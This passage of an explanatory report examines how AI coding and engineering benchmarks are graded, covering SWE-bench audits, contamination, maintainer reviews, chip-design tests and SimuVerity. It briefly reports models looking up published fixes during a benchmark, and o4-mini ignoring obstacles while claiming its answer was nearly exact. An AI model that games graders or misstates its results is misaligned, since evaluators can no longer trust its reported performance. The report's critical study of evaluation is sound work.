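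All 500 tasks come from twelve Python repositories. Django supplies nearly half, and the five largest repositories supply over 80 percent. About 87 percent of the tasks are bug fixes, and 9 percent are feature requests. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

Most of the repairs are small. The reviewing engineers estimated that an experienced programmer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39 percent of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 percent. The quickest repairs change five lines on average, and those in the next group change 14. The reviewers expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When engineers tried four of the tasks in the quickest group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although Brand and Denain note that these engineers may not have known the code well.

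The tasks are small because the makers chose repairs that came with their own tests and a clear description, and such repairs are more likely to fix one isolated fault than to redesign the whole program. An agent that does well on SWE-bench Verified has shown that it can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python programs. These tasks barely test the other skills needed to write a new program or work out what a client with a vague request wants.

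### Correct work that fails

Tests can fail a correct patch (a false failure) or pass a faulty one (a false pass). False failures lower a model's score and false passes raise it, so a benchmark can have many of both and still produce a believable total.

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a false failure can happen. A user filed an issue asking for Pylint's diagrams of program structure to include type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the original fix wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function called anything else therefore fails before the tests check any diagrams.

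In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three separate faults in one function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

OpenAI looked for such problems in an audit published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). The tests required a particular way of writing the repair in 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, as in the Pylint task, and something the description had left out in 18.8 percent. Another 5.1 percent had other problems.

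The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16 percent of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent after checking 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed. OpenAI's figure deserves more weight because it rests on more tasks and many more reviewers.

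If those 82 tasks are impossible to pass fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit, so better programming could raise it only slightly more. A model could still exceed 84 percent by knowing what the hidden tests would check.

### Models that have seen the answers

Some models had information that the task descriptions did not explicitly give. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a Django option called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this option around version 4.1, and it added the option to its patch. The likely source of this information is Django's public release notes, which describe the change.

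OpenAI then checked for contamination more systematically. It had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and could change its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained. Where the signs of contamination were strong, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

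All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the two missing lines when given part of a sentence from the issue about Django's login function. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI published examples from this exercise but did not say how many tasks were contaminated. The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI still concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

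An agent can also find an answer during the test. In July 2026 the data company Scale AI had to change a benchmark in which agents write tests for existing programs. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the published fixes on the internet or in installed copies of the software. A human programmer might reasonably do the same at work, but finding a published fix is weak evidence that a model can help a client who needs a new one.

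### A harder benchmark with similar faults

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar method, but the tasks come from more varied software, including consumer applications and business services. Experts rewrite each description and add a list of requirements, so that the agent knows what the tests require. Some tasks use private code from start-up companies. The rest use public code under "copyleft" licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale expects that developers will avoid training commercial models on such code.

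The licences seem to have reduced contamination. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. The tasks were also harder at first. When the benchmark came out, the best models solved about 23 percent of them, compared with over 70 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3 percent.

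OpenAI audited these tasks too and published the results in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each of these tasks several times by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

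A model can score 80.3 percent even though about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work passes. Passing every sound task would give a score of only about 70 percent, so the model must have passed some broken ones too. Those make up at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark by the lower count of broken tasks, and at least 14.4 percent by the engineers' count.

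Lax tests explain only part of this. They were the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks by the lower count and 9.4 percent by the engineers' count. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed a requirement that the description omitted, or it may have seen the original repair. No one can tell which passes reflect skill without examining the patches.

### Faulty work that passes

Tests check only the cases their writers thought of. If the tests for Django's login function covered a missing username but not a missing password, a patch that handled only the username would pass even though it was only half of the fix.

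SWE-bench Verified is more likely to pass a faulty patch because its grader runs only the test files that the original programmer changed, not all of the program's tests. Brand and Denain cite research by Wang and colleagues, who ran all the tests and found that some passing patches had broken other parts of the program. A patch can also introduce new bugs that even the full set of tests misses.

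Tests also fail to measure much of what maintainers care about, such as whether the next programmer will be able to understand a patch, or whether it repeats code elsewhere in the program. To find out how much this matters, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review patches that had passed tests, and published the results in March 2026.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (a documentation tool), and one maintains pytest (a testing tool). The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

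METR put each patch into a private copy of the old repository, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any pull request. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had come towards an acceptable fix. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. Because the repositories were out of date, the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks. METR also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which favoured the models because human contributors would normally have to supply them.

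Maintainers have different tastes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore had the maintainers also review 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted had an adjusted rate of 50 percent. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human repair passed the tests.

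After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the models' average test score was 24 percentage points higher than their average acceptance rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58 percent of the models' attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would therefore fail a maintainer's review. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

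The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human repairs. The 95 percent interval around 68 percent runs from about 55 to 81 percent, and METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Even if the true figure were 55 percent, the gap would still be about 16 points, so the main result does not depend on the exact size of the adjustment.

The meaning of the gap depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches failed to fix the bug, or fixed it but broke something else, so their passes were plainly false. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These count as false passes if the claim is that the model can write code a project would use, but not if the claim is only that it can fix bugs. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers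 also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI found that many tests are unfair, but the results may differ because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample was small and came from only three projects. A patch that fails an unfair test can also have another fault that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

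METR did not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually receive comments and revise their patches. METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems with style and conventions. The blinding was also imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise an old repair or a model's typical style.

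The study offers only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

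The choice of grader had an even larger effect on METR's estimates of time horizon, which here means the length of task a model completes half the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes using test results and about 8 minutes using maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these figures are less stable than its usual ones because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. It also suggests that the gap makes it a little less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

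### Asking maintainers in advance

No one seems to have repeated METR's review with newer models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers in METR's study judged finished patches, while those who worked on FrontierCode wrote down beforehand what a patch would need for them to merge it. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 public repositories helped create 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

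Some requirements are "blockers", and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Any other patch earns a share of the marks based on how many requirements it meets and how important they are. Most blockers concern whether the code works, but some limit how much of the program the agent may change. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

FrontierCode includes safeguards against both kinds of grading error. To reduce false failures, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so a task like Pylint's would no longer depend on guessing `get_annotation`. To reduce false passes, the task's author tries to get a passing score with deliberately bad work, then fixes the grading wherever this succeeds. The agent must also write its own tests, and the grader runs them on the original, faulty code to check that they fail, because tests that pass there can't detect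 the bug.

The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the hardest 50. These figures are average marks. The share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high, since a patch that clears them can still lose marks for style.

The maintainers can be strict. In one task, the agent had to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings and make every existing warning use it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the screen. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. This counts as a blocker, so the patch scores zero. The objection is sound,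 but a human contributor would probably hear about it in a review and fix it in minutes, a chance the agent doesn't get here or in METR's study.

Cognition sells a coding agent and runs the FrontierCode benchmark itself. It keeps the tasks secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Its claim that FrontierCode makes 81 percent fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro therefore lacks independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that scores any run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

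### Newer benchmarks and their scores

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work than code repair. The agent works at a command line, typing text instructions to a computer. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, which has 89 tasks drawn from real work. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests. At the time, the best agents scored below 65 percent.

Terminal-Bench's developers treat the benchmark as software that needs maintenance. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that they changed 28 tasks in May 2026, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL query while the tests expected another system's query language. After the changes, at least one agent could solve every task. Version 3.0 replaced the easy tasks with harder ones, and the best score fell to 34.4 percent.

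A Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number, because the benchmark changes between versions. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, some because every current model always solved them and others because solutions had become public. It also repaired another 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task. When the first number in the version changes, developers must now run their models again. When only the second number changes, they just need to regrade the old work.

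Other companies have tried tasks that models can't have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from businesses, with tasks such as calculating taxes or correcting bills. Claude Fable 5.1 did best at 38.8 percent, or 31 successes in 80 runs. But the 80 runs cover only ten tasks, so a different ten could give a very different result.

Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities built a programming test from the failures of existing tools. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), they gathered 37,463 requests from real programming sessions and looked for signs of trouble, such as a user who had to rephrase a request or undo the agent's changes by hand. They chose 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 hidden requirements for them. The grader examines the code and opens each modified application in a browser, and a separate check excludes features that look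 right but don't work.

The table gives the best published score on each of these benchmarks and on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark for agents. Anthropic's newest model led FrontierSWE v2 in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Best model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
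| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Varied tasks at a command line | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | Terminal-Bench |
| FrontierCode, hardest 100 tasks (June 2026) | Code that maintainers would merge | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | Lu and colleagues |
| Real-SWE (September 2026) | Changes to private business software | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | Specific Labs |
| Alibaba's benchmark (November 2026) | Requests that had given users trouble | GPT-6 Astra | 26.4% | Arab48 |
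| FrontierSWE v2 (November 2026) | Programming by agents | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | Hindustan Times |

The scores differ so much mainly because the tasks and the standards differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 percent on FrontierSWE v2 but completed only 26.4 percent of Alibaba's tasks. Alibaba's figure is low partly because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble, so it is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds with ordinary ones.

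The same work can also get very different scores depending on how the grader counts partial success. Astra met an average of 69.9 percent of the requirements in Alibaba's tasks, but it met every requirement in only 26.4 percent of the tasks. With about 8.5 requirements per task, an agent with an independent 69.9 percent chance of meeting each one would complete about 5 percent of the tasks. Astra's failures must therefore cluster, with several in some tasks and none in many others. It completed 41 percent of the tasks that called for a local change, often based on an image or a recording, but only 17.9 percent of those that required coordinated changes across a whole repository.

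Developers also support their claims with single demonstrations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new models helped the company's engineers move software to new systems in projects that would otherwise have been infeasible. In another of Anthropic's examples, reported by Hindustan Times, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from scratch. The model directed more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network connection. This project is far larger than any SWE-bench task and is good evidence that a model can sometimes complete work on that scale. But one success doesn't show how often such attempts would work, and a system that starts may still contain code that no maintainer would accept.

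## How can an engineering design made by an AI system be graded?

An engineering design is harder to grade than a bug fix. A programmer who fixes a bug knows what the program should have done, so tests can check for that behaviour. With an engineering design, the requirements conflict, many different designs can do the same job, and there is no reference answer to compare them with.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models design tasks of this kind in *Toward Engineering AGI*. In one, the model designs the drive of a light wheeled robot by choosing its gear ratio, wheel diameter, battery capacity and mass. The robot must reach 3 metres per second, climb a 10-degree slope, and cruise on the flat for 30 minutes at 2.5 metres per second. Its motor delivers at most 0.3 newton-metres of torque at 4,000 revolutions per minute.

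Suppose the robot weighs 10 kilograms and has wheels 15 centimetres across. With a gear ratio of *r*, its speed at 4,000 revolutions per minute is 31.4/*r* metres per second, so *r* can't be more than about 10.5. On the slope, gravity and rolling resistance pull the robot back with about 18.5 newtons. If the gears lose nothing to friction, the motor pushes it forward with 4*r* newtons, so *r* must be at least 4.6. Any ratio between 4.6 and 10.5 meets both requirements. Raising the ratio improves climbing but reduces speed, and changing the wheel size or mass would shift the range. A grader that compared each answer with a stored ratio of 8 would reject most of the good designs.

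### From looking right to working

Graders can check a design in several ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, using the robot as an example.

| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| It looks right | A missing wheel | Wrong numbers in a tidy drawing |
| The file opens | A damaged or incomplete file | A model that crashes when someone simulates it |
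| It runs | Parts that don't connect | A robot that rolls back down the slope |
| It resembles a reference design | The wrong kind of mechanism | A bad gear ratio in a familiar layout |
| It meets its requirements in simulation, across operating conditions | A robot that is fast enough but can't climb | A requirement that nobody wrote down |

A grader who compares a design with a reference may pass a faulty copy or fail a good design that works differently. Simulation avoids both errors by testing what the design does. It has to cover the whole range of conditions, because a robot that works on flat ground may stall on a slope.

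### Chip code

Digital chip design illustrates these checks well because engineers describe chips in code. In register-transfer-level (RTL) code, written in a language such as Verilog, an engineer specifies what each register, a small store of bits, will hold after each tick of the chip's clock. Synthesis software then turns the code into a network of logic gates. A grader can therefore compile the code, simulate the circuit, and estimate the finished chip's size, speed and power use.

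*GRADE-RTL* (2026) arranges these checks in order. The first five test whether the circuit has the right inputs and outputs, whether the code compiles, whether its modules fit together, whether any module is incomplete, and whether the circuit behaves like a trusted reference. It then measures power, speed and area only for designs that pass, targeting both a reprogrammable chip and a custom 65-nanometre chip.

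The best-known early benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, consist of small, self-contained problems. An answer passes if the simulated circuit produces the correct outputs in a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and checks the results. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, reported that GPT-4o solved 63 percent of the problems in a later version of VerilogEval and that agents had reached 94 percent on such tests. They concluded that these benchmarks left little room to measure progress and covered too little of a hardware engineer's work. A more recent agent system, described in *Kolpona* (2026), scored 94.9 percent on VerilogEval and 92.0 percent on RTLLM.

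Pinckney and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built a harder benchmark called CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and 783 passed quality checks. The model has to write new circuits, complete or modify existing code, find bugs, answer questions, and write tests for other circuits. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34 percent of the single-turn coding problems. It solved 53 percent of the debugging problems but only 6 percent of those that required writing a checker, the part of a testbench that decides whether the outputs are right. This weakness matters because a manufacturer can't rewire a faulty chip after making it.

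Later CVDP results range from about half the problems solved to all of them. *Kolpona*'s system solved 46 of 78 (59.0 percent) of the problems that ask for a circuit from a written specification, compared with 48 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each solved 12 of 24 problems drawn from four categories.

In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reported a 100 percent pass rate on nine CVDP categories, VerilogEval, RTLLM and another benchmark, excluding one task they considered defective. Their agent used GPT-5.3 and could run the benchmarks' own tests after each attempt and then revise its work. It passed 47.8 percent of all the tasks after the first round. On CVDP's code-completion problems, it started at 3.2 percent and needed 82 rounds to finish.

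Retrying is reasonable, since engineers also simulate a circuit and correct it many times, but they don't usually get to use the acceptance test while correcting their design. The result shows that the agent can keep working until a circuit passes a given set of tests, which is useful to a company that has good tests, but not how often it would produce a correct circuit without them. Yu and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, say they don't consider AI hardware design solved.

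### Testing the tests

The more often an agent can retry, the more the result depends on the quality of the tests. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) measured this quality by mutation testing, which plants small faults in a correct circuit, such as a reversed comparison or a missing reset, and counts how many the testbench catches. A testbench that misses a planted fault would probably miss the same mistake in a model's work.

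Bhadra applied this method to RTLLM and set 95 percent as the minimum acceptable catch rate. Of the 46 testbenches he could audit, 72 percent fell short. Three caught no faults, and two of those passed circuits whose main output was the opposite of the correct one. In another task, which he left out of the count, RTLLM's own reference circuit failed its own testbench. So some of the high scores on RTLLM probably include faulty circuits, although the audit can't show how many because it tested planted faults, not models' answers.

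Bhadra is an independent researcher working alone, and his own benchmark had similar problems. He first believed that all 60 of its main testbenches met the standard, then corrected the number to 49 and finally to 46. He couldn't audit CVDP the same way because NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions to prevent contamination.

Engineers often judge a testbench by its coverage, the share of the circuit's code that it runs. But a test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produced, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that the testbench will catch faults. In one *DVBench* (2026) task, GPT-6 Astra wrote tests that ran every line and branch of a circuit but caught only 80 percent of the planted faults.

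Even a good testbench can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Formal equivalence checking avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a new circuit always gives the same output as a trusted reference circuit. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark, VeriThoughts, that grades circuits this way. The proof compares behaviour, so the new circuit may have a completely different structure from the reference. But a new design often has no trusted reference, and if the reference contains a mistake, a circuit with the same mistake will pass.

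### Power, speed and area

A circuit can behave correctly and still be too large, slow or power-hungry to use. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) therefore runs synthesis software on each circuit and includes area, delay and the software's warnings in the score. Delay is the time a signal takes to get through the circuit's slowest path, and it limits the clock speed.

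AI systems do less well by these measures. In *FormalRTL* (2026), several agents together wrote circuits, some over 1,000 lines long, and checked them formally against a software model. The circuits were correct but typically larger and slower than versions engineers had optimised by hand. This may be partly because the researchers put correctness first.

Improving a circuit's power, speed or area usually worsens another of the three, so anyone grading designs with a single score has to decide how to trade them off. *VeriAgent* (2026) uses 1/(delay × area × power), compared with the same figure for a reference circuit. A circuit with half the area, twice the delay and the same power therefore scores the same as the reference, even if the customer needs the speed.

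Bhadra scores a circuit by dividing the reference circuit's area, delay and power by the new circuit's and taking the geometric mean of the three ratios (the cube root of their product). A circuit with a tenth of the reference's area but twice its delay and power scores ∛(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.36. This beats the reference's score of 1 because one extreme strength outweighs two weaknesses. To limit this effect, Bhadra caps the score at 1.5 and gives zero to any circuit that behaves incorrectly or misses its required clock speed. Without the requirement to behave correctly, an agent could raise its score by leaving out functions, since this makes a circuit smaller.

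Engineers can disagree about these measurements even for the same chip, as they have in the dispute over Google's method for arranging a chip's parts.

### Design tasks from nine fields

Guo and colleagues extended grading by simulation beyond chips. Their benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields: operating systems, computer architecture, control systems, mechanical systems, structures, digital hardware, analog circuits, robotics and signal processing. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85 that were unclear, impossible or not really about design. Each remaining task has a reference design that meets every requirement, which proves the task is possible.

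The grader extracts the model's choices, such as a robot's gear ratio, and runs a simulation or calculation suited to the field. It awards up to 100 marks but passes only designs that meet all the requirements. A controller that keeps a machine stable but reacts too slowly can earn some marks and still fail.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4 percent, and an average of 49 marks. It passed 63 percent of its attempts at the ten robotics tasks. None of the 12 models and settings passed any attempt at the five analog circuit tasks. Each model tried every task three times, and o3 wasn't very consistent. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved 61 percent on all three attempts.

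The researchers also examined why three of the models failed. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints together accounted for roughly 55 to 67 percent of the errors they identified, and calculation mistakes for at most 9 percent. In one robotics task, o4-mini had to find a route around obstacles for a vehicle with a limited turning circle. It ignored the obstacles, gave the straight-line distance to the goal, 49.96 metres, and claimed that this was within about 0.05 metres of the correct answer. A reader who judged only whether the answer looked right might well have accepted it.

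At least one of the published explanations is wrong. The task was to design a controller for a machine that tends to vibrate, and to write the controller as a fraction in a variable *s*. For the first part, o4-mini found (17.96*s* + 17.04)/(3.3166*s*), then divided top and bottom by 3.3166 to get (5.414*s* + 5.137)/*s*. Guo and colleagues say this last step wrongly changed the controller's strength, but dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value. If the grader compared the individual numbers with a stored answer, it marked correct work as wrong. A simulation would have shown that the two expressions describe the same controller, apart from rounding.

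Like Yu and colleagues' chip agent, the models did much better with feedback. Guo and colleagues let four models retry 71 of the tasks after seeing the grader's scores, measurements and logs. After ten rounds, o3's pass rate had risen to almost 60 percent, although the analog circuits still failed. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the figures are an outdated measure of what AI systems can do.

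### SimuVerity

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI models and graded their work in more detail. The benchmark uses Simulink, a program in which engineers build a working model of a machine by connecting blocks that stand for its parts. Its 101 tasks cover ten fields: mechanical, thermal, fluid and biomedical systems, power electronics, robotics, cars, batteries, aerospace and communications. The agent reads a specification and can build the Simulink model in any way that meets it.

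To make each task, experts chose or built a working reference system, ran it and recorded how it behaved. They based the specification and the tests on this record. The tasks have 595 test scenarios in total, about six each. Some vary the load or the surroundings, some introduce faults, some follow the system as it starts up or recovers, and some check that the right causes produce the right effects. The agents could not see the scenarios, the reference models or the scoring programs, and had no internet access.

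In one task, an agent designs the drive for an electric car's axle, which has to accelerate the car and recover energy when it brakes. The specification requires the car's speed to follow from its mass and the forces on it, so the agent can't get a good score by playing back a stored, realistic speed curve. One scenario checks for this by reducing the accelerator signal and testing whether the motor's torque and the car's speed respond.

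Each model must pass three gates before it can earn any marks:

1. The agent has delivered a Simulink file.
2. The file loads, compiles and runs.
3. The model has the required working parts, connects them properly, and produces usable measurements in the tests.

The grader then scores the model from 0 to 100 on up to six dimensions. Experts decide which dimensions apply to each task and how much weight each gets. The table shows the weights for the electric axle and the scores of one model built by Claude Opus 4.8.

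| Dimension | What the grader checks in the axle | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the torque matches the torque requested | 0.25 | 100.00 |
| Output quality | Whether the torque, current and ride are smooth | 0.10 | 100.00 |
| Mechanistic fidelity | Whether the electrical and mechanical parts affect each other properly | 0.25 | 78.25 |
| Control and causal integrity | Whether the pedals produce the right responses | 0.20 | 71.88 |
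| Robustness | Whether performance holds up in other conditions | 0.10 | 99.90 |
| Dynamic response | Whether the drive starts and brakes without delay | 0.10 | 100.00 |

The overall score is a weighted geometric mean. The grader raises each dimension's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

score = *G* × *v*₁^*w*₁ × *v*₂^*w*₂ × … × *v*ₙ^*w*ₙ

Here *v* is a dimension's score and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. *G* is 1 if the model passes all three gates and 0 otherwise. The axle scores 88.03, slightly below the 88.93 an ordinary weighted average would give.

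The difference grows when one dimension is very weak. Suppose a design is graded on six equally weighted dimensions from 0 to 1, and five score 0.9 while one scores 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.77, but the geometric mean is 0.9^(5/6) × 0.1^(1/6), or 0.62. If the weak dimension scored 0, the geometric mean would be 0. This suits engineering, where a smooth and accurate drive is no use if the brake pedal does nothing. In Bhadra's geometric mean, one strength could offset two weaknesses because a circuit could beat the reference tenfold on area. SimuVerity caps each dimension at 100, which limits how much a strength can offset.

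### What the agents achieved

Each of the six agent systems tried every task three times. The table shows the share of attempts that passed each successive gate and the average score over all attempts, counting failures as zero.

| System | Delivered | Ran | Qualified | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 41.7 |
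| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.8% | 80.9% | 53.8% | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.0% | 48.2% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Reference systems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0 |

A test that stopped at the second gate would count 86.5 percent of Opus 4.8's attempts as successes. But only 76.9 percent qualified, and those averaged about 56 marks, so the average across all attempts was 42.9. The drop was even larger for GLM-5.3-Flash, which submitted a file almost every time, but few of its models had the required parts properly connected. The reference systems scored 96.0, which shows that the requirements are achievable.

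Opus 4.8's overall score of 42.9 is calculated with a geometric mean and isn't the percentage of tasks it completed. An ordinary average would give it 50.3 and put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead with 50.7. Neither the choice of formula nor the original scores can settle which model is better. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the original scores runs from about 6 points in favour of GPT-5.5 to 8 in favour of Opus 4.8.

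Opus 4.8 failed in different ways in different fields. In power electronics, only 44 percent of its models qualified. In battery systems, 87 percent did, but they averaged only 38 marks. A company that wanted an agent for battery work would learn little from the overall score. The figures for each field are also rough, because each field had only 9 to 11 tasks.

The agents could run simulations while they worked, and this was essential. Zhang and colleagues chose ten tasks on which Opus 4.8 had done well and repeated them without letting it run simulations. Its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9. Choosing its best tasks may have slightly inflated the first score, but that can't explain a fall of 70 points.

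### Resemblance to the reference

Earlier Simulink benchmarks gave designs credit for resembling a reference model. To check whether this is reasonable, experts sorted the 95 models that Opus 4.8 delivered in its first run by how closely their structure matched the reference.

| Structure | Models | Qualified | Average score, all | Average score, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 39 | 87% | 52.1 | 59.8 |
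| Partly similar | 43 | 84% | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| Different | 13 | 69% | 42.4 | 61.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's resemblance to the reference is a poor guide to its engineering performance, and they are right when it comes to judging a single model. Half of the 24 best models were only partly similar to the reference or entirely different from it. One agent replaced a detailed physical model of a wheel loader with a few simplified equations and scored 85.1. Seven of the 39 models closest to the reference scored zero, including a radar system with a familiar layout that could not correctly estimate a target's distance or speed.

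On average, though, the models close to the reference did best, mainly because more of them qualified. Resemblance to the reference is therefore some, though weak, evidence that a design works. Among the models that qualified, the nine that differed from the reference did slightly better than the close ones, but nine is too few to establish a real difference.

### Checking the grader against experts

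A scoring formula this elaborate could easily measure something other than good engineering. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked two experts to rate 30 of the models Opus 4.8 built from 1 to 5. The models covered all ten fields and ranged from failures to high scorers. The experts studied the specification, the model and the simulation results. They didn't know the grader's scores and didn't discuss their ratings.

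The experts gave the same rating to 21 models, differed by one point on seven, and differed by two points on the other two. The rank correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' average rating was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Zero scores might have inflated this figure, since complete failures are easy to agree on, but the correlation was still 0.88 among the 18 models with scores above zero.

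This is good evidence that the grader ranks models much as experts would. It doesn't establish what score is good enough, because two graders can agree on the ranking but disagree on the pass mark. All 30 models also came from one agent system, and a different system might make mistakes that the tests don't catch. The experts relied on the same simulations as the grader, so their agreement with it can't reveal errors in the simulations.

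### What simulation cannot certify

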